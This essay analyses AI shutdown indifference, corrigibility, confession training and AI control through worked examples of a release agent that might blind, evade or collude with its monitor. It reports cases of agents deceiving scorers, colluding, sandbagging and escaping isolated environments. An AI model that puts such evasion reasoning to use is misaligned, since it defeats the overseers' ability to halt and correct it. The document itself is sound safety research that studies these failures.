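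Out of 1,000 attempts, the designers get 700 sound releases, 240 halts and 60 flawed releases that the monitor missed. Without compensation, they would get 1,000 sound releases if the agent lost less by repairing flaws than by blinding the monitor, and 300 flawed releases if the reverse were true. Compensation is therefore better when designers cannot make blinding the worse option for the agent. It has the same effect as a secret monitor, since in both cases the agent acts as if no halt will come, but it doesn't require secrecy.

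Partial compensation can do better still when the agent can repair some flaws but not others. Suppose blinding the monitor takes 30 points off the agent's score, repairing a flaw takes off 10, and a halt scores 75. Submitting a release with a known flaw is then worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 75 = 80. Repair is worth 90 and blinding 70, so the agent repairs the flaws it can and submits the rest without blinding the monitor. Any score for a halt between 62.5 and 87.5 has this effect. But if blinding takes off only 5 points, no score does, because the agent keeps blinding the monitor until a halt scores more than 93.75, and above that score it has no reason to repair anything.

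The agent neglects repairs because its objective gives sound and flawed releases the same score. With a fact-conditional goal, under which a flawed release scores 0 when it ships, the agent would still have a reason to make its releases sound.

### Rewards that depend on events the agent can influence

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes several methods, including compensation. Its example is a robot at a concert venue that hands out wristbands at the door to people it takes to be adults and later serves drinks at the bar. Half of the visitors are adults, and judging by looks is correct two times in three. The robot can check someone's ID, but loses 1 point for doing so. A human checks one person in a hundred and corrects any mistake, which also loses the robot 1 point. At the bar, the robot gains 1 point for serving someone with a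 wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, it averages about 0.50 points per person. If it gives one to everybody, it averages 0.99, because the human rarely catches the robot and everyone can buy a drink. The wristband works much like a monitor's verdict, because the robot can influence it and the robot's later reward depends on it.

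Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if the agent's policy doesn't affect its probability. One remedy, the policy counterfactual, replaces whether a person has a wristband with whether they would have one if the robot had checked everybody's ID. This event is unriggable because it depends only on the person's age, so the robot gains nothing from extra wristbands and serves only people it believes to be adults. They note that this method doesn't suit cases where humans want to use the event to control the agent. A monitor's verdict is such an event. If the agent's reward depended on the verdict that some default release would have received, the agent would have no reason to respond to the verdict on its actual release.

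With the causal counterfactual, the robot follows the wristband again and has no reason to manipulate it. Drinks now count only for people whom the human has checked. Serving a checked adult gains a point, and serving a checked minor loses one. The robot can't influence who gets checked or how old they are, so it gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. At the bar, it usually doesn't know whether the human has checked a person, but the wristband narrows the possibilities. Someone with a wristband can't be a checked minor, because the human would have taken the wristband away, so the robot can only gain by serving them. Someone without one can't be a checked adult, so the robot can only lose by serving them.

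Effective disbelief makes an agent act as if some unriggable event Z could never happen. The designers fix the agent's reward at a constant c whenever Z happens, so its expected reward is

c × P(Z) + (1 − P(Z)) × E[R | not Z]

The agent can't change P(Z), so it can only improve E[R | not Z], its expected reward if Z does not happen. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle works this way, with Z as the event that somebody reads its answer. The method doesn't work for an ordinary halt, because the agent can change the probability of being halted. It would try to make a halt more or less likely whenever c differed from the reward it expected without a halt.

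### Learners that ignore interruptions

Some learning algorithms need no compensation. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning that estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ max_a Q(s′, a)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action taken there, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose an operator interrupts by replacing the agent's next action. Q-learning is an off-policy method, meaning that its update uses the best next action regardless of which action is taken. The interruption therefore does not affect its estimate, whereas Sarsa's update uses the operator's action.

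For example, suppose the best next action is worth 100, but in 24 percent of cases an operator replaces it with one worth 0. With no discounting and no other reward, a Q-learner values the previous step at 100 and a Sarsa learner values it at 76. The Sarsa learner will therefore learn to prefer ways of working that operators interrupt less often. Armstrong and O'Rourke correct this by adding back the difference in value between the action the agent would have taken and the action it took, multiplied by γ and the learning rate.

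This result covers only interruptions that replace an action. If a halt instead puts the agent into a state where it can get no more reward, a Q-learner will learn to avoid that state like any other bad outcome. Hudson (2025) similarly objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* that this approach works only if the states the agent can represent include neither the agent itself nor the shutdown signal. A capable agent that knows about its monitor would not meet that condition.

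### What an indifferent agent neglects

Soares and colleagues want an agent to do more than accept shutdown. It should also repair safety measures that break, or at least report them, and ensure that any new agent it creates accepts shutdown too. An indifferent agent will not give up any utility to do either.

Suppose the agent writes a helper program. A helper that stops during a halt takes extra work, so the job scores 99 with it and 100 with one that doesn't stop. U_S gives 0 for a complete shutdown and −1,000 if the helper keeps running. With the helper that stops, the compensation is 99 − 0 = 99, so a halt scores 0 + 99 = 99. With the other helper, the compensation is 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, so a halt scores −1,000 + 1,100 = 100. The compensation cancels the penalty, however large it is, so the agent scores higher by writing the helper that doesn't stop.

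The same reasoning applies to the monitor itself. If the monitor crashes and restarting it would lose the agent a point, the agent will leave it off. If deleting the monitor's logs to free disk space would gain the agent a point, the agent will delete them. Indifference to being halted removes the agent's reason to attack the monitor, but the agent may still damage it while doing other work.

Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids the problem with helpers but makes agents act as if they had false beliefs, so the agents may take bad gambles. Soares and colleagues also point out that somebody has to define U_S. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping its machines at once might endanger people nearby, but taking the building down safely could require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

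The compensation is fragile too. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction from its own reward. They suggest cancelling slightly less than all of the reward it expects after the change, which would probably make the correction more stable. Hudson notes that basing compensation on the agent's expectations also rewards it for becoming overoptimistic just before a halt.

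### Arranging for bad outcomes to end in a halt

In the scheme that Soares and colleagues analyse, a halted agent is compensated with the average value it would expect if nobody pressed the button. The agent can raise that average by changing which outcomes lead to a press. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the compensation rises to 10 and the agent gets 10 however the coin lands.

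Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. The agent brings about an unfavourable verdict whenever things have gone badly, whereas under a halt rule it would steer evidence to get a favourable one.

A release agent could do the same by planting flaws. Suppose its objective gives 100 for a popular release and 20 for an unpopular one, and the two are equally likely. If it leaves the releases alone, it expects 60. If it plants an obvious flaw in every unpopular release, the monitor stops all of these and only popular ones ship, so the agent is compensated at 100 for each halt. An indifferent agent also has a reason to disable anything that would halt it after good news. Soares and colleagues warn that it might try to change programmers who tend to shut it down when it is doing well.

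This problem may be easier to fix than the neglect of helpers. Soares and colleagues suggest basing the compensation on what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button. If the coin landed tails, it would have done so without the press too, so the agent would get nothing for pressing.

### Agents that trigger each other's halts

Making an agent indifferent to its own halt does not make it indifferent to the halts of other agents. In *Indifference*, Armstrong (2019) describes two self-driving cars that train for a race on a cold track. The race will be in the tropics, so the trainers do not want the cars to learn to avoid ice. Whenever a car skids, they brake it remotely and compensate it. Each car then has no reason to stay off the ice, but it has a reason to push the other car onto it.

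Suppose Car 2 has a 40 percent chance of winning, and is certain to win if the trainers brake Car 1. Winning is worth 1. If Car 2 forces Car 1 onto the ice and so makes the trainers brake it, Car 2 raises its own expected reward from 0.4 to 1, while Car 1 gets 0.6 in compensation and loses nothing. Armstrong's solution corrects both rewards whenever the trainers brake either car. Car 1 still gets 0.6, but Car 2 now loses 0.6, so it gains nothing by forcing Car 1 onto the ice.

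David Manheim objected in a comment on Armstrong's post that designers need to know a great deal about every agent to calculate these corrections, and that adding a new agent could make the corrections wrong. The objection matters for companies that run many agents under one monitor. If two release agents compete for the same users, each may gain by planting flaws in the other's work, even if neither loses anything by being halted itself.

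### Making a halt attractive

Designers could also make a halt worth more than carrying on. Gillen's proposal for a fact-conditional goal includes extra utility for shutdown as an escape valve, in case the agent finds a way to rig the check. But the agent may then stop when nothing is wrong. Suppose a halt scores 120. An agent with a sound release gets 100 by shipping it, but if it plants a flaw that the monitor catches 80 percent of the time, it expects 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 120 = 116. If the agent can halt itself, it will do so immediately for the full 120 and never ship anything.

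A smaller bonus causes a milder version of the same failure. If a halt scores 80 and the agent can halt itself, it abandons every task on which it expects to score less than 80, including difficult tasks that its designers want it to try.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson go further and propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would shut such an agent down in return for useful work. If it became able to shut itself down without permission, it would do so, which would alert people to its dangerous abilities. It would have no reason to hide a flaw from a monitor that could halt it.

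Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that wants its shutdown button pressed, but cannot press it, might do deliberate harm to make its programmers press it. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their design can overcome this problem. Designers could also reduce the harm by making a halt easy to get, since an agent that can trip an alarm with a trivial error has no need to do serious damage, but they would then get less work out of the agent.

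### Incomplete preferences

Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Their preferences would be incomplete, so slightly improving one run would not make them prefer it to a run of a different length. An agent that ranked stopping today equal to working for a week, by contrast, would prefer the week if it were made slightly better. Thornley's agents would still prefer better outcomes to worse ones among runs of the same length, so they can still be useful.

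Such an agent will not give up anything to change when it stops. It will not give up 5 points to blind a monitor, because this lowers its score whether the release ships or a halt comes. For the same reason, it will not give up 10 points to make a repair that avoids a halt. Incomplete preferences therefore have the same drawback as compensation in the release example.

Hudson makes a different objection to a later version of Thornley's proposal, in which agents choose as though they could not affect how long they will run. He argues that very unlikely events can then dominate their choices. Suppose plan A is worth 100 if the agent runs to the end and 0 if it stops on the first day, while plan B is worth 60 either way. The chance of stopping on the first day is one in a million, so A is clearly better. An agent that ignores this probability and weights the two run lengths equally values A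 at 50 and B at 60, so it chooses B.

### The Corrigibility Transformation

Hudson's own proposal gives the agent a free way to refuse a halt, then rewards it for not using it. The method covers changes to the agent's goal as well as shutdown. It works as follows:

1. With every action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or reject any halt that arrives through proper channels. Rejecting a halt uses up no points.
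2. A predictor estimates the total reward the agent would get under its original goal if it took the action and rejected any halt.
3. The agent receives this estimate as its reward, whether it accepts or rejects. It places no value on later rewards, so it has no reason to keep running in order to collect them.
4. The agent gets a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

In the release example, an agent that has found a flaw and can refuse a halt would score 100 by submitting the release, 95 by blinding the monitor and 90 by repairing the flaw. Accepting halts adds δ to each score, so the agent scores highest, at 100 + δ, by submitting the release and accepting the halt. Blinding the monitor would lower its score by 5, because the estimate already assumes that the agent can refuse a halt without penalty. But the transformation does not restore the motive to repair the flaw, since the original goal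 never rewarded soundness.

The agent gains by accepting a halt even if the estimate is inaccurate, because the same estimate applies whether the agent accepts or rejects the halt. Designers can also give the reward after the agent has chosen an action but before the action takes effect. By then, the agent can no longer raise its reward by altering its own beliefs.

Hudson extends the method to helpers by letting an agent reject halts on behalf of every agent it creates, and by penalising it for creating agents without the same design. He acknowledges that designers would need a workable definition of when one agent has created another. The method also does not discourage an agent from disabling the monitor if doing so uses up no points.

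Hudson tested the transformation on small neural networks in two grid worlds. In one, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach a goal worth 32 points. Each tile had a 90 percent chance of shutting the agent down unless it had pressed a button to disable that tile. Only one tile gave a proper shutdown command, which the agent was supposed to accept. Hudson trained five kinds of agent 64 times each and tested them in two environments where this tile was active. The transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89 and 92 percent of tests, about as often as the command arrived. No other kind accepted it in more than 10 percent of tests.

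One kind of agent had no option to reject the shutdown command. It learned to prevent the command instead, and in one environment it pressed a disabling button in 80 percent of tests. Another kind would have received 128 points for accepting shutdown, four times the reward for reaching the goal, but it accepted in only 9 percent of tests. It had first trained on routes where it rejected shutdown, so it may have tried accepting too rarely to learn that this brought a larger reward. An escape valve can therefore also fail because the agent never learns to use it.

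The large bonus worked much better in the other grid world, where agents picked fruit and some fruit triggered a change of goal. When fruit was plentiful, the average acceptance rate was 98 percent for transformed agents, 96 percent for agents with the large bonus and 5 percent for ordinary ones. The bonus did less well when fruit was scarce. Both experiments are encouraging signs that agents can learn goals of this kind, but the agents were very simple, and Hudson says tests on language models are still needed.

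### Rewarding honest reports separately

An external monitor may miss flaws that the agent knows about. The agent could report these flaws itself if it lost nothing by doing so. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to make such reports.

After giving its main answer, the model receives a further message requesting a confession, a report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. Neither the confession nor its score affects the reward for the main answer. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward for doing so and keep what it gained by misbehaving.

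Suppose the release agent ships a flawed release, earns 100 points for shipping, and can then earn 10 more for an honest report. It scores 110 if it admits a known flaw and 100 if it hides the flaw. If admitting the flaw cancelled the 100 points for shipping, the agent would be left with 10 and would do better to stay silent.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write confessions and tested it on tasks meant to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess 4.4 percent of the time. That figure seems to be a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the model may fail to confess more often than that when it misbehaves. Most failures to confess came from confusion, such as when the model had not noticed its mistake.

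A further experiment tested whether the model would learn to deceive the judge of its confessions. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and a weak judge that was bad at counting scored both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge by writing the required number after each sentence, whatever the sentence's real length. But its confessions became more honest during training, and by the end it admitted to nearly all of its failures.

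Barak and colleagues attribute this to how easily a true confession can be proved. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 percent chance of tricking the grader, so that tricking the grader earns more reward on average. If a lie in the confession also works half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time. This is likely, because a model that has cheated can usually point to exactly what it did.

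The argument is weaker for flaws that a judge would be unlikely to find. If the judge would notice an unreported flaw only 1 percent of the time but would misunderstand an accurate report of it 5 percent of the time, the model scores better by not reporting the flaw. Self-reports may therefore work best for blatant cheating, which external monitors are also more likely to catch. Barak and colleagues add that a model might answer every question honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

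In their follow-up tests, an improved version of the training made models more likely to admit that bad behaviour had broken an instruction, except in a test of sandbagging, in which a model does badly on purpose. The prompt for that test warned that a model scoring above 50 percent would not be deployed. In most of the apparent failures to confess, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to avoid triggering this rule.

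Honesty learned on easy questions may carry over to more serious ones. *Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) tested whether models would reveal a hidden objective when questioned. The models had been trained only to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, according to *Split Personality Training* (2026). Questioning them identified hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. The untrained model lied under the same questioning and scored 0. The trained models also revealed 28 to 100 percent of the details of their objectives.

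OpenAI's method trains the same weights to do the task and to confess, so training on confessions could change how the model does the task. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights that are switched off while the model produces its main answer, so training the reporter cannot affect that answer.

*HACKTRACE* (2026) provides some evidence on what happens when a self-report does affect the reward for the task. It compares two penalties for cheating on programming tasks, one based on a self-report score and one on a detector trained on behaviour. In one set of runs, the self-report penalty reduced the reward for honest passes by an average of 0.6 units, while the detector penalty barely reduced it. In another set, the cheating rate was 1.2 percent with the self-report penalty and 0.3 percent with the detector penalty. These results show that a penalty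 based on self-reports can fall heavily on honest work, but they do not show that models learned to lie in their reports.

Keeping reports free of consequences is harder once a model is in use. A confession comes after the answer, so designers who want to stop a flawed release have to ask for the report before the release ships and then act on it. An agent that cares only about its reward for the report has no reason to mind a halt, but one that wants the release to ship still loses 100 points by its own measure if an honest report leads to a halt, so it has the same reason to hide the flaw as before. Designers would also have to compensate that agent for the halt.

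Rewarding honesty also does not give the agent a reason to look for flaws. An agent that has never tested its release can truthfully report that it knows of no flaw. OpenAI's format helps because it scores the model on how fully it lists its uncertainties, so an honest report should mention that the release is untested. Designers could then hold the release back and test it themselves.

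## Designs that assume the agent will work against its monitor

Rewarding an agent for halts or for honest reports protects a monitor only if the agent responds to those rewards as its designers expect. AI control, meaning safety measures intended to work even if the agent tries to defeat them, does not depend on that response. Designers assume that the agent will act on its motive to defeat the monitor, which they leave in place, and argue that the attempt would fail or that a safeguard would catch it in time.

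### What a control argument has to establish

Designers who rely on an indifference method need to know how the agent values a halt, while those who rely on control need to know what the agent can do, what their safeguards would detect, and whether anyone could stop the agent before it did serious harm. They can investigate all of this by having people or other models play a hostile agent.

Watching a cooperative agent doesn't show how well a monitor works against an agent that tries to evade it. A monitor that catches 80 percent of accidental flaws may catch far fewer if the agent chooses flaws that the monitor tends to miss. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed a standard under which OpenAI's monitoring must "withstand deliberate, strategic, and sustained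 attacks" from the company's own agents.

Besides detecting attempts, a design can limit what a system can access or affect, which reduces the harm from an attempt that nobody notices. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's security measures as limits of this kind.

Designers can set out the whole argument as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the release agent, the case might claim that the agent can blind its monitor but can't affect a second check, that the second check usually discovers the blinding, and that a halt follows before the release ships. The argument fails if any of these claims is false.

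### How likely detection has to be

Suppose the agent has found a flaw, and blinding the monitor loses it 5 points. The second check discovers the blinding with probability r and halts the release, which then scores 0. Blinding the monitor is therefore worth

100(1 − r) − 5 = 95 − 100r

If the agent can repair the flaw, repair takes 10 points off its score and leaves it with 90, so it prefers repair to blinding the monitor when r is above 0.05. If it can't repair the flaw, its alternative is to leave the monitor in place and hope the flaw is missed, which is worth 20 points. The check then deters blinding only when r is above 0.75.

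An honest way out lowers the required detection rate from 75 percent to 5 percent. More generally, if blinding loses the agent b points and its best honest option is worth a, the condition is

r > (100 − b − a) / 100

Each point added to the honest option lowers the required rate by one percentage point, so easier repairs can make up for a weaker check.

They could also penalise the agent in addition to the halt. If discovery takes off a further 100 points, blinding is worth 95 − 200r, and both thresholds halve, to 2.5 and 37.5 percent. But this works only if the agent cares about the penalty.

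False alarms weaken the agent's incentive to behave honestly. Suppose the check also halts a fraction f of honestly repaired releases. Repair is then worth 90 − 100f, so r has to exceed f by more than 0.05 for the agent to prefer it. A check that halts one in five releases whether or not the agent has interfered gives the agent no reason to behave honestly. Designers can reduce the harm from false alarms by making the first response reversible. OpenAI describes a monitor that pauses a session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

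The calculation assumes that the agent compares expected scores, knows r, and can't collude with the second check. The first assumption matters most when r is low. Suppose r is 0.1 and every flaw is repairable. An agent that calculates correctly will be deterred by the second check and will repair all 300 flaws in a thousand releases. An agent that blinds the monitor out of a habit learned in training will ship 270 of them, because the check catches only 30.

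The agent's estimate of r can also be wrong. If it thinks r is 0.02, it values blinding the monitor at 93 and goes ahead, even if the true figure is 0.1. An agent that overestimates r may refrain even when the check is weak. If the second check colludes with the agent, r falls to zero, so designers have to make the check collusion-proof, as they would a first monitor.

A low detection rate is more useful over many releases if designers withdraw the agent the first time they catch it. With a 5 percent detection rate, they have about a 51 percent chance of catching at least one of 14 independent attempts. This helps little if a single flawed release could do irreversible harm.

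### Evidence from 2026

Agents have already worked against checks without anyone instructing them to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another even though they were meant to be isolated. Many of them worked together to deceive their evaluation's automated scorer, and about 700 joined the July attack on Hugging Face.

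The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that unintended faults in the evaluation made impossible. No honest work could earn a passing score, so they had no equivalent of repairing the flaw. If the release agent's best honest option were worth 0, the check would have to catch blinding more than 95 percent of the time to deter it. The July agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, which led them to look for ways to mislead the check instead of giving up. One incident can't establish that they were calculating as the model assumes, but it is a good reason to give agents an acceptable way to report that a task can't be done.

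Misbehaviour may be getting harder to detect even as models behave better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but less likely overall to violate safety and security restrictions. The evidence that it is harder to monitor comes largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring.

If a newer model attempts harm less often but its monitor catches a smaller share of the attempts, the two changes can cancel out. Suppose an older model attempts something harmful in 2 of every 1,000 tasks and a monitor catches 80 percent of the attempts. A newer model makes half as many attempts, but the monitor catches only 60 percent. In both cases, 0.4 attempts per 1,000 tasks go undetected.

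Flag counts are also hard to interpret when monitorability changes, because they can fall if a model behaves better or if the monitor misses more. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI's separate alignment evaluations support the explanation that Astra behaved better, but the flag counts alone can't rule out that the monitor also missed more.

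*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which two outside testers, from METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring. They tested the system as it stood in July and did not assess changes then in progress. They could read OpenAI's internal code and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. Such a test is closer to the evidence a control argument needs than a count of past alarms, because it concerns what agents could do if they tried to evade the monitors.

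The system has since caught a real breach. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that in September a model reached the live internet from an environment meant to be isolated. OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The speed is encouraging, though an agent that set out to hide from the monitors would be a harder test.

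In September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was still working towards full safety cases. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the accompanying guidelines cover this stage of training but not deployment. The guidelines combine training against misbehaviour with containment and monitoring, in case that training fails to improve the models' motives. These safeguards include a system that can automatically pause a run.

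### The non-adversarial principle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a non-adversarial principle that seems to conflict with control. Under this principle, designers should never build a system that searches for ways to defeat its safeguards and then rely on the search failing. Designers who want an off switch should first ask how to make an agent that wants the switch to exist, and only then ask how to defend the switch.

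In the release example, designers might measure r at 0.3 for every way of blinding the monitor they have thought of, which is high enough when the agent can repair the flaw. But if the agent finds another way with the same 5-point loss and a detection rate of 0.02, it scores 93, which beats 90. The relevant r is the one for the agent's best option, and designers can't measure it for options they haven't imagined. A more capable agent considers more options, so its best one will be at least as good as a less capable agent's.

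Designers cannot easily stop an agent from searching for ways around its monitor. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reproduces material from MIRI, argues that solving hard technical problems takes the same kind of thinking as finding ways around a programmer's constraints. An agent that gave up at every obstacle would be safer but not very useful.

Arbital's *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* argues that an agent should, at a minimum, have no incentive to interfere with any of its safeguards. Ideally, it would want them in place, so if its off switch broke, it would tell its programmers or, if they didn't respond, try to fix the switch.

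A fact-conditional goal can produce an agent of the second kind. The earlier version of this goal scores 0 for shipping a flawed release and 40 for a halt. If the agent can't test its releases, it expects 70 without a monitor and 70 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 40 = 79.6 with one that catches 80 percent of flaws. It would therefore give up to 9.6 points to restart a crashed monitor, whereas an indifferent agent would give up nothing. If the agent has its own free and accurate test, it expects 82 with or without the monitor, so it merely tolerates the monitor.

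Arbital nevertheless recommends toleration as the more practical aim. An enthusiastic agent might replace the off switch with its own idea of what an off switch should do. Many safeguards also matter only after something else has gone wrong, perhaps unnoticed, which is when a design that requires the agent to have exactly the right attitude is least dependable. Arbital makes an exception for agents that rewrite their own code or build other agents, because they need a positive reason to carry the safeguard over to the new code or agent.

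### Motives that nobody can verify

Developers who follow the principle can't yet verify the motives of their current agents, so they need some protection that works even if those motives are bad. In November 2026, OpenAI said that during research it relies heavily on security and restricted environments because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of those environments to test the containment.

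MIRI's own arguments suggest that this situation could last a long time. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes workshops where mathematicians tried to specify an agent that would let people switch its goal but wouldn't provoke them to do so, and nobody came up with a really good idea. The essay also warns that training an agent to accept correction may teach it something that looks right in training but goes wrong once it is more capable.

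But MIRI doesn't conclude that developers should fall back on control. It points out that safeguards are needed exactly when an AI is not fully aligned, which is also when the AI has an incentive to subvert them. The essay argues that someone can think people should stop trying to build superintelligence without sharing MIRI's confidence about how hard the problem is.

The objection to control is that it weakens as the agent becomes more capable relative to its monitor. Suppose the second check detects blinding 80 percent of the time with one generation of agents, 40 percent with the next and 4 percent with the one after. It deters the first generation even from hiding flaws that can't be repaired. It deters the second only when the flaw can be repaired, and it doesn't deter the third at all. A safety case written for the first generation would be invalid for the third, even with the same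 check in place.

OpenAI accepts much of this. Its *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) acknowledges that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It proposes that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds, and its criteria for passing the first focus on monitorability. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier. In it, he asked developers to agree on the monitoring improvements needed before each threshold.

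Under such a rule, developers would use control only while it works and stop before it fails. They would need to measure r well enough to see the failure coming, but a capable agent that wanted to pass could make r look higher than it is by behaving badly only when it expected not to be caught. Developers would also need their competitors to stop. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for shared standards.

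Developers could instead try to keep r high by making the monitors more capable too. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Using more capable monitors addresses the gap in ability, but carries a greater risk of collusion than using a weaker, trusted monitor.

### Using both approaches

Yudkowsky's principle allows safeguards as a fallback. A nuclear power station has a containment shell in case its core melts down, but its operators do not plan on a meltdown. OpenAI similarly describes alignment as its main protection against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. It relies more on monitoring and restricted environments during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment.

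Using both approaches can also reduce how much of each is needed. For the agent that loses only 5 points by blinding the monitor, compensation alone couldn't prevent blinding without also removing the reason to repair flaws. If designers score an ordinary halt at 75 but give 0 when the second check discovers blinding, leaving the monitor in place with a known flaw is worth 80, as in the earlier example of partial compensation. A detection rate above 15 percent then deters blinding when repair is impossible, compared with 75 percent without compensation. When repair is possible, repairing the flaw is still the agent's best option, at 90.

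A weaker check is enough only if the agent values the compensation. Suppose designers install a check that catches blinding 20 percent of the time, and training has failed to make the agent care about the 75 points. If none of the flaws can be repaired, the agent will blind the monitor for all 300 flawed releases in a thousand, and 240 will ship. Designers who want protection in case they are wrong about the agent's motives therefore have to build the check as if there were no compensation, and aim to catch blinding 75 percent of the time.

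If there is a 10 percent chance that an agent is hostile, and safeguards would fail against a hostile agent 20 percent of the time, the chance that the agent is hostile and the safeguards fail is 2 percent. But the 20 percent has to come from tests in which something seriously tries to defeat the safeguards. A failure rate measured on cooperative agents can't be used instead, however low it is.

Successful deterrence also makes an agent's motives harder to judge. An agent that wants sound releases repairs every flaw it finds, but so does an agent that would hide flaws if it expected to get away with it. If designers took a long clean record as proof of good motives and removed the second check, the second kind of agent would go back to blinding the monitor, and its record would not show the change.
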